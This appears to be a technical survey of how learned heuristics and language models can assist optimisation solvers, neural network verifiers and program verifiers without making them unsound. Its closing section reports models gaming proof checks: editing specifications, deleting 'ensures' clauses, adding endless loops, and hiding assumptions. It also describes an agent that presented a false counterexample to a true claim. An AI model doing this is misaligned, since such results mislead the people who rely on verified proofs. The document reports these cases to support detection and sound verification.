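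The evidence is more encouraging for users who solve many similar problems. Hou and colleagues also tested their rule on problems that arise in verifying neural networks. It solved all 80 in an average of 35 seconds and 1,014 nodes, while the default solved 72, averaging 66 seconds and 1,745 nodes. For comparison, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that the whole solver was about 2% faster than version 9.0 on a broad test set and solved 888 problems instead of 886. A rule that nearly doubles the speed on one family of problems helps people who solve those problems, but a general solver can't adopt it as the default.

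### Diving and predicted solutions

Some models predict values for the variables instead of guiding the search. In neural diving, as *FMIP* (2025) describes it, a network estimates how likely each value is for each variable. The program uses these estimates to fix some of the variables in several ways, runs an ordinary solver on the resulting smaller problems in parallel, and returns the best solution. Fixing y = 1 in the example is a dive with one variable.

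The solution (3, 1) is feasible, since 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22 ≤ 24 and 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 ≤ 6, and it is worth 19. The relaxation of the full problem shows that no solution exceeds 21, so this one is at most 2 below the optimum. To prove a tighter bound, the solver also has to search y = 0 and y ≥ 2. It finds a solution worth 20 at (4, 0), and the bound of 18 rules out y ≥ 2.

Predict-and-search is less rigid. For variables that can only be 0 or 1, let Z be those that the program expects to be 0 and let U be those it expects to be 1. *Constraint Matters* (2025) gives the condition that the program adds:

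(sum of x over Z) + (sum of 1 − x over U) ≤ Δ.

The left-hand side counts the variables that differ from their predicted values, so the solver may change at most Δ of them. *SHSP* (2026) points out that the method becomes neural diving when Δ = 0. A larger Δ can lead to better solutions, especially when new constraints force a variable to take an unlikely value, but it also enlarges the search, according to *EnerGNN* (2026).

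If Δ is too small, there may be no solution left. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (2025) deals with power lines that an operator can switch off when they might start a fire. Fixing too many lines as "on" can make the smaller problem infeasible even though the full problem has a solution. As with fixed values in SAT, a result of "no solution" for the smaller problem does not show whether the original problem has one.

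The same condition also shows how to keep the guarantee. Its left-hand side is always a whole number, so every solution outside the region satisfies the opposite condition, with "≥ Δ + 1". A solver that searches the predicted region first and then the rest is just branching on a more complicated constraint. A good prediction gives it a strong incumbent early, which helps it discard nodes, and a bad one only slows it down. But searching the rest can take most of the running time, so a program that skips it will look much faster. It should report its solution as feasible, not optimal, and include a proven gap if it has one.

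### Choosing cuts and inventing them

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but the relaxation's current best point violates. In the example, one eighth of the first constraint plus one quarter of the second gives

x + y ≤ 4.5.

Since x + y is a whole number, it can be at most 4. The point (3, 1.5) violates the cut x + y ≤ 4. With this cut, the relaxation's best point is (4, 0), which has objective value 20, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

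Each cut also makes the relaxation larger, so solvers add only some of the cuts they derive. Choosing among proven cuts is a choice point because it doesn't change the answer, which in the example is 20 with or without the cut. *Interpretable Cutting Plane Selection for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Using Genetic Programming* (2026) evolved a readable formula for ranking cuts. With this formula, SCIP ran 6% faster on average than with the default selection and twice as fast as with a recent neural method. In *MILP-Evo* (2026), a language model wrote the selection code. For independent-set problems, the best version scores the cuts SCIP has already derived and keeps at most 30% of them.

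As with branching, a sensible score can still lead to a poor search. Cheng and Basu prove that choosing the cuts that most improve the initial bound can produce an exponentially larger tree than choosing them by a simple geometric measure.

A model that writes new cuts can make the answer wrong. If it proposes x + y ≤ 3 in the example, the solver loses (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) and wrongly reports the feasible solution (3, 0), with value 15, as optimal. Hou and colleagues mention EvoCut, a system in which language models write and refine candidate cuts. A candidate may keep the best solution of every test problem but remove the best solution of the next one, so it needs a proof that covers the problem at hand. The multipliers ⅛ and ¼ and the rounding step prove x + y ≤ 4, and a short program can check that proof wherever it came from.

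### Node selection, presolve and configuration

Learned node selection passes the same test as long as the model only reorders the open nodes. Liu and colleagues trained their model on problems with known optimal solutions to prefer nodes that still contained the optimum. On their standard auction problems, learned node selection alone needed 685 nodes, learned branching alone 307, and the two together 252. According to Gasse and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained a model in 2018 to discard nodes as well as order them. Discarding a node without a proven bound is the error that produced the answer 18 in the example.

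Presolve simplifies the problem before the search starts. For example, 6x + 4y ≤ 24 implies x ≤ 4, so the solver can add that limit. A model may choose which proven simplifications to try and in what order, since each keeps at least one optimal solution. But it must not add an unproven limit. If it predicts x ≤ 3 because most similar problems had small values, and the solver adds that limit, the solver returns 19, which is not the optimum.

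SCIP has more than 1,600 parameters, and *BenLOC* (2025) benchmarks models that learn to set the parameters of such solvers. Most settings affect only speed, but some change what counts as optimal. If a model can raise the permitted gap to 15%, the solver in the example can stop at a solution of value 18 while the dual bound is still 20⅔. The user should therefore fix the permitted gap, the time limit and the numerical tolerances, and let the model choose the other settings.

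## Rounding errors and valid bounds in numerical solvers

A model can safely choose the branching variable only if every bound the solver computes is true. MILP solvers compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after each operation. They also apply tolerances, so a typical solver treats 2.9999999 as the whole number 3 and accepts a solution that violates a constraint by a millionth. The solver can therefore discard the best solution even when the model only chooses among legal steps.

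### How the branching order can change the answer

In the earlier problem of maximising 5x + 4y, the optimum is 20 at (4, 0). Suppose two nodes are still open. The node with x ≤ 3 contains (3, 1), worth 19, and the node with x ≥ 4 contains (4, 0). Because 5x + 4y is always a whole number, the solver may round each bound down. If rounding errors turn the bound for x ≥ 4 from 20 into 19.999999999, the solver rounds it down to 19. If it has already found (3, 1), it then discards the x ≥ 4 node and reports 19 as the optimum. If it visits the x ≥ 4 node first, it finds (4, 0) and correctly reports 20.

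Whether this error loses a solution depends on the search order, because a false bound makes the solver discard the solution only if the incumbent is good enough. The order also determines which relaxations the solver computes, and therefore which rounding errors occur. Real solvers allow for a small error before they round, which would prevent the loss in this example, but no fixed allowance covers every error.

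Tolerances can produce wrong answers without any rounding. Suppose a factory costs 100 to open and must make at least one unit:

minimise 100z subject to x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1,000,000z, with z equal to 0 or 1.

The true minimum is 100, but the relaxation sets z to 0.000001, at a cost of 0.0001. A solver with a tolerance of one millionth accepts this z as 0 and returns a solution in which a closed factory makes the unit almost for free. A better branching rule would not help, because the solver treats no variable as fractional and so has nothing to branch on.

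Such failures can occur even when every number in the problem is a small integer. Neumaier and Shcherbina's *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* gives an example on which many leading solvers of the time failed. More recently, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* compared SCIP versions 10.0 and 9.0 and excluded runs with numerically inconsistent results, which removed one of 1,047 runs on linear problems and 36 of 845 on nonlinear ones. These counts don't measure the true error rate, because the comparison can miss an error that both versions make.

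Training can add to the danger if it rewards small search trees and nobody checks the answers, because a branching rule that happens to trigger false discards will then score better than one that doesn't.

### A bound that is valid for any multipliers

A solver can protect itself by computing each bound in a way that stays true despite errors. Write the relaxation as

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u.

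Here c lists the costs, each row of A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and l and u confine each variable to a range. Together these ranges form a box. Choose any multipliers y ≥ 0, one per constraint. For every x,

c·x = y·(Ax) + (c − Aᵀy)·x,

because the last term subtracts exactly what the first one adds. If x satisfies the constraints, then Ax ≥ b, and since no multiplier is negative, y·(Ax) ≥ y·b. The last term is at least its minimum over the box. Therefore

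c·x ≥ y·b + min over the box of (c − Aᵀy)·x.

This minimum is easy to compute because each variable contributes to it separately. A variable takes its lower limit if its entry in r = c − Aᵀy is positive and its upper limit if the entry is negative.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be whole numbers from 0 to 10, and

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4.

The relaxation has its minimum of 2⅔ at x₁ = x₂ = 1⅓. The best multipliers are ⅓ and ⅓, which floating-point numbers can't represent exactly. The table shows what happens with other multipliers:

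| Multipliers | y·b | Entries of r | Minimum over the box | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 and 0.33 | 2.64 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 | 2.64 |
| 0.34 and 0.34 | 2.72 | −0.02 and −0.02 | −0.4 | 2.32 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 0 and −1 | −10 | −6 |

With multipliers of 0.34, y·b alone is not a valid bound, since 2.72 exceeds the relaxation's minimum. The correction of −0.4 lowers it to 2.32, which is valid. Both 2.64 and 2.32 can be rounded up to 3 because x₁ + x₂ is a whole number, so two-digit multipliers are enough to prove that (2, 1) is optimal. The wild guess of 1 and 0 for the multipliers gives a valid but useless bound.

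The computer also rounds while it evaluates this formula. Processors can round any result down or up, and a safe program chooses the direction so that rounding errors can only lower the bound. It rounds y·b down, computes a lower and an upper value for each entry of r, and uses whichever gives the lower total. On a machine that keeps only two significant digits, 0.33 × 4 = 1.32 would round down to 1.3, and the bound would be 2.6 instead of 2.64.

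Neumaier and Shcherbina showed that such quick steps before and after an ordinary linear solver guarantee that branch and bound loses no solution, provided that all variables have limits of reasonable size. If the upper limits in the example were 1,000 instead of 10, the correction for 0.34 would be −40 and the bound −37.28. If a variable has no upper limit and its entry in r is negative, the calculation gives no bound. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* deals with such cases by correcting the multipliers until they satisfy the required conditions exactly, which takes less time than solving every relaxation exactly.

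The derivation requires only that y ≥ 0, so the multipliers, like u in the earlier example, can come from any source, including an inexact solver, an earlier node or a neural network.

The same formula can prove that a node has no solution. With c = 0, it gives a lower bound on 0, so a positive result is a contradiction and no x can satisfy the constraints. Multipliers that prove this are called a Farkas certificate, and Farkas's lemma guarantees that they exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that a checker can test both kinds of certificate in exact fractions, in time proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Discarding a node then no longer depends on a solver's tolerances.

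### Exact solving

SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, added an exact mode that solves MILPs without tolerances. It reads the input as fractions, so 0.1 means exactly one tenth. For most nodes, it solves the relaxation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then derives a safe bound from the result. It calls a slower exact linear solver when this approach fails and in some other cases, such as when a node's bound is close to the incumbent's value. In the factory example, exact SCIP would branch on z = 0.000001, because it branches on a fractional variable however small the fraction.

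Several features connect the exact mode to learned heuristics:

- SCIP's core runs an added component, such as a branching rule, only if its author has marked it as safe for exact solving.
- The built-in branching rule still computes its trial relaxations in floating-point arithmetic. Their results help to rank the variables, but SCIP does not use them to fix variables or tighten limits.
- If a heuristic proposes an approximate solution, SCIP rounds and fixes the whole-number variables and solves for the others exactly. A neural network's prediction could go through the same repair.

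Exact solving is slower than floating-point solving. SCIP's developers ran three versions of the solver on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, with a two-hour limit and three random seeds per problem. The default floating-point version solved 342 runs, a version restricted to the features available in exact mode solved 235, and the exact version solved 161. On the 153 runs that all three solved, the average times were 118, 223 and 798 seconds. Losing the features that exact mode lacks, which developers may still add, made SCIP about 1.9 times slower on these runs, and solving exactly made it a further 3.6 times slower.

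### Certificates for branch and bound

Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against bugs in the solver. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) therefore introduced a certificate format, now known as VIPR, in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*. They also extended an earlier exact version of SCIP to write VIPR files. A VIPR file contains the problem, the claimed bounds, a solution and a list of derived inequalities. Each inequality must follow from earlier ones by adding non-negative multiples of them, by rounding, or by combining two cases that cover all possibilities.

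Here is a proof in this style that 5x + 4y cannot exceed 20 in the running example:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6x + 4y ≤ 24 | Given |
| 2 | x + 2y ≤ 6 | Given |
| 3 | y ≤ 1 | Assumption |
| 4 | y ≥ 2 | Assumption |
| 5 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20⅔ | ⅚ of line 1 plus ⅔ of line 3 |
| 6 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20 | Line 5, rounded down |
| 7 | 5x + 4y ≤ 18 | 5 times line 2 minus 6 times line 4 |
| 8 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20 | Lines 6 and 7, since y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 2 |

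The checker recomputes each line in fractions and tracks which assumptions it depends on. Lines 5 and 6 assume y ≤ 1, and line 7 assumes y ≥ 2. Line 8 needs neither assumption, because every whole number y satisfies one of them. Together with the solution (4, 0), line 8 proves that 20 is optimal. The file doesn't record why the solver branched on y, so the check is the same whether or not a model made that choice. If a faulty branching rule split the problem into y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3, the two cases would not cover y = 2, and the checker would reject the final step.

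SCIP comes with a checker written in C++, and the CakeML project provides another that its developers proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. According to SCIP's developers, writing and checking a certificate takes no longer than solving the problem. However, the certificate starts from the problem after presolve, so a bug in presolve could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem. For problems with only 0/1 variables and whole-number data, users can certify presolve separately with the pseudo-Boolean proofs described in a later section. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a programming error could also make the problem in the input file differ from the one the user meant to solve.

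Proofs can also be too large for the checker. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) deals with one case of a conjecture about families of sets. Earlier researchers had solved this case with exact SCIP but without a certificate, which they estimated would exceed a terabyte. The new approach split the problem into 38 parts and produced a VIPR certificate for each. The certificates total 14 gigabytes, and the checker validated them all in 1,970 seconds of processor time. They do not prove that the 38 parts cover the whole problem. If the split had missed a part, all 38 certificates would still be valid, but the conjecture could fail in the missing part.

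### Bounds and splits in neural network verification

Verifiers for neural networks also use branch and bound, and they are just as prone to rounding errors. A typical task is to prove that no small change to an image's pixels alters the class a network assigns to it. A counterexample is a changed image that the network classifies differently. Anyone can test one by running the network, but showing that none exists requires a proof.

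Such networks alternate linear steps with non-linear functions, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the others. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If the bound is not positive, the verifier can split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, which allows tighter bounds.

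One method, α-CROWN, uses bounds with free parameters. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1. For any slope α from 0 to 1,

ReLU(z) ≥ αz,

because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. To prove that ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.4 is always positive, the verifier replaces ReLU(z) with αz and gets (α − 0.5)z + 0.4. The minimum of this over the range of z is 0.4 − |α − 0.5|. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0.4, which proves the property, but with α = 0 it is −0.1, which proves nothing. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the neurons by gradient ascent. A trained model could propose them instead, as long as the program moves any slope outside the range back to 0 or 1.

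The decision about which neuron to split is a choice point, and researchers have trained models to make it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites an early example, Lu and Kumar's *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Hou and colleagues' learned branching rule, described in the previous section, nearly doubled SCIP's speed on problems of this type.

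### Proofs about a network that no computer runs

In neural network verification, rounding affects the network being verified as well as the verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, which encodes verification as a MILP and solves it with the commercial solver Gurobi. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify only just certified it as safe, then had the verifier find the image within the permitted range of changes that was closest to being misclassified. They added random changes of about two ten-millionths to that image until the real network misclassified it. The resulting images were still within the permitted range, so they were counterexamples to properties that MIPVerify had certified.

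An exact solver would not prevent this attack, because the network itself rounds when it runs. The order of operations alone can change a result. In standard double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) gives 2⁵³ + 2. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the same network and had to search for counterexamples to each separately.

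Ordinary images rarely lie so close to a decision boundary, so the flaw matters most when an adversary picks the input or supplies the network. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* covers the second case, using networks designed so that their actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. A safe verifier has to bound the rounding errors in the running network as well as those in its own calculations. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) describe a verifier that does this for different orders of operations, and a publication is in preparation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead checks the C code that computes the network, and provides 912 test problems with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

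### Planted counterexamples and the 2026 competition

Most verification benchmarks don't include the correct answers, so if one verifier claims a proof and no other finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the claim is true. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with 26 small networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. Each input is a known counterexample to one property, so any verifier that claims to prove one of these 206 properties is wrong.

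Three established verifiers failed the test. By the published percentages, the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 of the false properties as verified. Its developers suspect a problem in how it worked with Gurobi but did not find the exact cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a step that averages neighbouring values. Both relied on the same library, which assumed that the averaged blocks never overlap, so checking one verifier against the other would not have exposed the false proofs. The library's assumption was an ordinary programming error that safe rounding would not have prevented.

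The choice of splits can also affect how often a given bug causes an error. On one of these networks, α,β-CROWN "verified" all nine false properties when it split on neurons but only six when it split the range of inputs. With the same change, NeuralSAT's count fell from nine to three.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest comparison. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. These are the results of five of the 13 tools on the main track, which had 3,373 problems:

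| Tool | Score | Properties reported as proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The winner's only incorrect result was on one of the 60 SoundnessBench problems. A two-person team had Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It beat nearly every tool that specialists had developed over years, and nobody found an error in its results. But when tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore earns full points when counterexamples are too hard for the other tools to find.

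SobolBox samples the network at many inputs, estimates the range of outputs, and reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation. Its answers may usually be right, but they are guesses about the inputs it didn't sample. Its developer describes them as unsound, yet the organisers penalised only two of its results.

Floating-point arithmetic complicates even the checking of counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small amount, so a valid proof and a "counterexample" to the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers rejected a tool's proof only if another tool's counterexample satisfied the conditions exactly in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the environment.

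### Verifiers that produce proofs

If each claimed proof came with a certificate, users would not need a rival tool to find a mistake. Marabou can already produce such certificates. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each of Marabou's proofs as a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf lists multipliers that show that the constraints in that case contradict each other. The checker confirms that the splits cover all cases and that each leaf is a valid Farkas certificate.

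*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can therefore affect the check too. Researchers have since built a separate checker in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The proof still concerns an idealised network whose arithmetic doesn't round.

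The main obstacle is proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Better splitting rules would therefore shorten the proofs as well as the search. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

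## Learned invariants, ranking functions and barrier functions

Splitting on a neural network's neurons produces a finite number of cases, but a program loop may run any number of times, so checking it pass by pass may never end. To cover all the passes at once, a verifier needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. No algorithm finds a useful invariant for every program, but a model can guess one, and a sound solver can check whether the guess meets the conditions for a proof. The same method can prove that a program stops or that a computer-controlled machine stays safe.

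### Three conditions for a loop invariant

This program raises x by 1 and y by 2 until x reaches n:

```
x := 0; y := 0
while x < n:
    x := x + 1
    y := y + 2
```

Let n be a whole number, zero or more. To prove that y = 2n at the end, an invariant must meet three conditions:

1. It holds when the program first reaches the loop.
2. If it holds and the loop continues, it still holds after the next pass.
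3. If it holds and the loop stops, the desired result follows.

The candidate "y = 2x and x ≤ n" meets all three. It holds at the start, when x and y are 0. Each pass through the loop adds 2 to both sides of y = 2x, and x was below n before the pass, so it is at most n afterwards. When the loop stops, x is at most n but not below it, so x = n and y = 2n.

Other candidates fail, and the solver can return a counterexample for each:

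| Candidate | Condition it fails | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| y = x | 2 | x = 0, y = 0, n = 1 leads to x = 1, y = 2 |
| y ≤ 2n | 2 | x = 0, y = 2, n = 1 leads to y = 4 |
| y = 2x | 3 | x = 5, y = 10, n = 3: the loop stops, but y is not 6 |

The candidate "y = x" is false. The other two are true whenever the program reaches the loop, but they are too weak. Their counterexamples are states that the program never reaches but the candidates don't exclude. The claim y = 2n is true, and rejecting the three candidates does not disprove it.

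We used the same three conditions earlier to show that a solver stays sound whichever legal steps a model picks. In program verification, the model instead supplies a candidate invariant. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing verifier to check whether the candidate always holds at the loop, and whether the target property holds if we assume the candidate. If both checks succeed, the property is proved. If the verifier finds a violation of the property while assuming the candidate, that violation is real even if the candidate is false, because an assumption can only remove possible runs of the program.

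### Ranking functions

The three conditions do not show that the loop stops. If it runs forever, any claim about the final value of y is vacuously true, because there is no final value. To prove that the loop stops, we need a ranking function, which assigns each state a non-negative whole number that falls with every pass. Such a number cannot fall forever. In the example, n − x works because the invariant x ≤ n keeps it from going below zero and each pass lowers it by 1.

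Ranking functions can also prove that something keeps happening in a system that never stops. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks as ranking functions for hardware designs. They run a second, simple machine alongside the design. Some of this machine's states are marked, and a run of the design violates the required property only if the machine can pass through marked states infinitely often. If the ranking function never rises, and falls at every step that leaves a marked state, no run can violate the property.

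One example is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties and fills again. The proof that it keeps becoming full uses a function that starts at 14 just after the buffer was full and falls by 1 at each step, reaching 1 when the buffer is full again.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats invariants, ranking functions and the functions that control engineers use as one family. Suppose a room is x degrees from its target temperature, and a controller halves x every minute. The room starts within 1 degree of the target, and a distance of 3 degrees or more is unsafe.

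A barrier function B proves that the room stays safe if

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state, and
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B is also at most 0 in the next state.

The function B(x) = x² − 4 meets all three conditions. The statement "B(x) ≤ 0" is simply an invariant of the controller's loop.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, which here means that the room returns to its target. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step that starts away from the target. V(x) = x² works because each step divides it by four. Unlike a ranking function, V may fall forever without reaching zero, so the proof also needs technical conditions such as continuity. For systems that change continuously instead of in steps, V's rate of change must be negative away from the target.

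Engineers usually build Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics of the system. A neural network can replace this manual work if a solver then checks the Lyapunov conditions for every state, not just those in the training data.

### Learning from counterexamples

When a candidate fails, its counterexample can improve the next one. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train a network on sample steps of the system until it meets the conditions on all of them.
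2. Have a solver search every possible step for a violation.
3. If there is none, the network is a valid certificate. If there is one, add it to the samples and go back to step 1.

Soundness rests entirely on step 2. Poor training can make the loop run forever, but it can't make it produce a false proof.

Giacobbe and colleagues convert each trained network to whole-number arithmetic before the check, so the solver can represent it exactly. The conversion changes the function slightly, but the check is still sound because the solver checks the converted version. Nobody needs to run the network afterwards, so the certificate avoids the mismatch between actual and idealised arithmetic that causes problems for network verifiers.

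The method solved 180 of 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with five hours allowed per task. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the better of two academic tools solved 117. The method failed on all ten tasks from a video controller, where training got stuck. The random samples covered the designs so well that only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample.

With a language model, the counterexample can go into the next prompt instead of the training data. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti and Jalote, 2025) combined OpenAI's reasoning models with the SMT solver Z3 in this way. It found invariants for all 133 small C programs in a standard benchmark, up from the previous best of 107. Each program took one or two proposals and between 14 and 55 seconds. *ExVerus* (2026) uses counterexamples to repair proofs in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust.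 It solved 101 tasks that an older system, AutoVerus, could not, and missed 26 that AutoVerus solved.

### How much language models help

A guessed invariant is useful only if the verifier would not soon have found one itself. Wei and colleagues measured this on 866 programs from a software verification competition, using a verifier that can find its own invariants. The best of nine models, GPT-5.2, proposed 710 invariants that the verifier could prove. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, these invariants let the verifier solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, it solved only one more program with them than without them. But on a separate set of programs that the verifier could not solve alone in ten minutes, the guesses let it solve 24.

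Most failures came from weak candidates rather than false ones. In a sample of 50 timeouts, 19 candidates repeated the claim to be proved, four nearly repeated it, nine were trivial bounds, and seven were false.

Real systems need invariants for whole programs more often than for single loops. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from Rust systems such as operating systems and storage software. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of them, averaging 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. It did much worse on software that manages clusters of computers, where a human expert typically has to strengthen an invariant until every step preserves it. Opus 4.5 proved 41% of the tasks, at $96 each, without the intermediate results that people had stated for this project.

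Newer models do better. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translated designs of distributed systems from the specification language TLA+ into Verus. With up to three attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro proved all 40 tasks in the test set. The set favours Opus 5 because it contains only tasks that an Opus model had already proved in a more elaborate set-up. In that set-up, agents proved 3,094 of 5,160 automatically translated tasks.

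Claims that something eventually happens were the hardest. Each of the eleven models tested had ten tasks for each type of claim, making 110 cases per type. The models solved 58 cases for this type and between 73 and 76 for each of the other three.

### What a check costs

A SAT proof checker follows a list of steps, but the conditions for an invariant or a barrier function cover every state of the system, so checking them is itself a search problem. Giacobbe and colleagues used networks with only two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons, and checking still took longer than training on 97% of tasks.

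*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) identifies verification as the main challenge for neural Lyapunov functions. Simple range calculations often give bounds too loose to prove anything over a large region, and SMT solvers scale poorly to larger networks. The paper's method limits how sharply the network can curve, uses those limits to tighten the bounds, and splits the region into smaller pieces where the bounds are still too loose.

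Some solvers for real-number formulas, such as dReal (described in *Descriptive Control Theory*, 2014), decide only up to a tolerance. When such a solver reports that no violation exists, the answer is exact. Its only other answer is that a violation exists once the conditions are slightly loosened, which may be a false alarm.

False alarms are hard to avoid near a system's target. In the room example, one step lowers V by 0.75x². With a tolerance of 0.001, the solver may report a violation anywhere within about 0.036 degrees of the target, because V falls by less than the tolerance there. An engineer can exclude a small region from the check, such as everything within 0.1 degrees of the target. The proof then shows that the temperature comes within 0.1 degrees of the target, but not that it settles exactly at the target.

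*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) objects that a neural barrier function at the centre of a safety argument is "entirely sub-symbolic, and itself unverified". The objection is decisive if engineers have only tested the function on samples, but much weaker if a sound solver has checked all the conditions, since people can rely on a certificate without understanding it. They still need to trust the solver, though dReal can reduce that need by producing proofs that a proof assistant can check.

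### Rejected candidates and imperfect models

Suppose draughts can also shift the room's temperature by up to 1.2 degrees a minute. From 2 degrees away, the room can then reach a distance of 2.2 degrees, so B(x) = x² − 4 fails the third condition. But the room is still safe, and B(x) = x² − 6.25 passes because from 2.5 degrees away the room can reach at most 1.25 + 1.2 = 2.45 degrees.

A rejected candidate is therefore not evidence of a fault in the system. To report a fault, a tool must prove that it exists. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gives the example of a function meant to add 1 to every number in a list and return the average. A faulty version adds 1 only to the total. For the list [0, 0] it returns ½ instead of 1, and a verifier can confirm that this result is wrong.

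Agents sometimes give up on a true claim and call it false. Strelbytska and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to prove that a group of computers never has two leaders at once, but instead offered a ten-step counterexample. A second agent, told to be sceptical, found that the system's rules did not allow the first step, and the original agent then proved the claim. The claim was trivially true, because a design mistake prevented any group of two or more computers from ever electing a leader.

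A correct proof can also be about the wrong system. If the engineer had left the draughts out of the model, B(x) = x² − 4 would have passed every check. The proof that y = 2n assumes y can grow without limit, but if the program stores y as a signed 32-bit integer, y overflows when n = 2³⁰. TLA+ has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it offers no way to check that a company's code still matches its design. Verus can in principle connect the design to the code, since both can be written in the same language, but Strelbytska and colleagues leave that step to future work.

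### What a model may add to a program

In Verus and in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, people write the specification and the proof into the program itself. Here is the example loop in Dafny:

```
method Double(n: int) returns (y: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures y == 2 * n
{
  var x := 0;
  y := 0;
  while x < n
    invariant y == 2 * x && x <= n
    decreases n - x
  {
    x := x + 1;
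    y := y + 2;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines are the specification. The "invariant" line is the loop invariant, and the "decreases" line is the ranking function. A model can safely write the invariant and the ranking function, as well as assertions and helper lemmas, because the verifier proves each of them before relying on it. The model must not edit the specification, and it must not add assumptions, because the verifier uses those without proof. After "assume false", Dafny would accept the program even if each pass added 3 to y.

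Strelbytska and colleagues enforce this rule with two automatic checks. One confirms that the code and specification are unchanged apart from added proof material. The other rejects any new construct that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Searching the text for "assume" is unreliable because an agent can import such a command under another name or hide it in a macro. For the same reason, *DafnyPro* (2026) uses Dafny's own parser to strip the model's annotations and compares the remaining code with the original. *DafnyPro* found that simpler checkers miss some changes. Strelbytska and colleagues used a stricter design to test models, in which the model returns only the body of the proof and the system inserts it into a fresh copy of the file.

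Models break the rule in practice. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), the most common violation is editing the specification. One model deleted the keyword "ensures", which turned the results it had to prove into conditions it could assume. Another placed an endless loop just before the end of a function, so the function never returned and every claim about its result held trivially. Verus now requires a ranking function for every loop.

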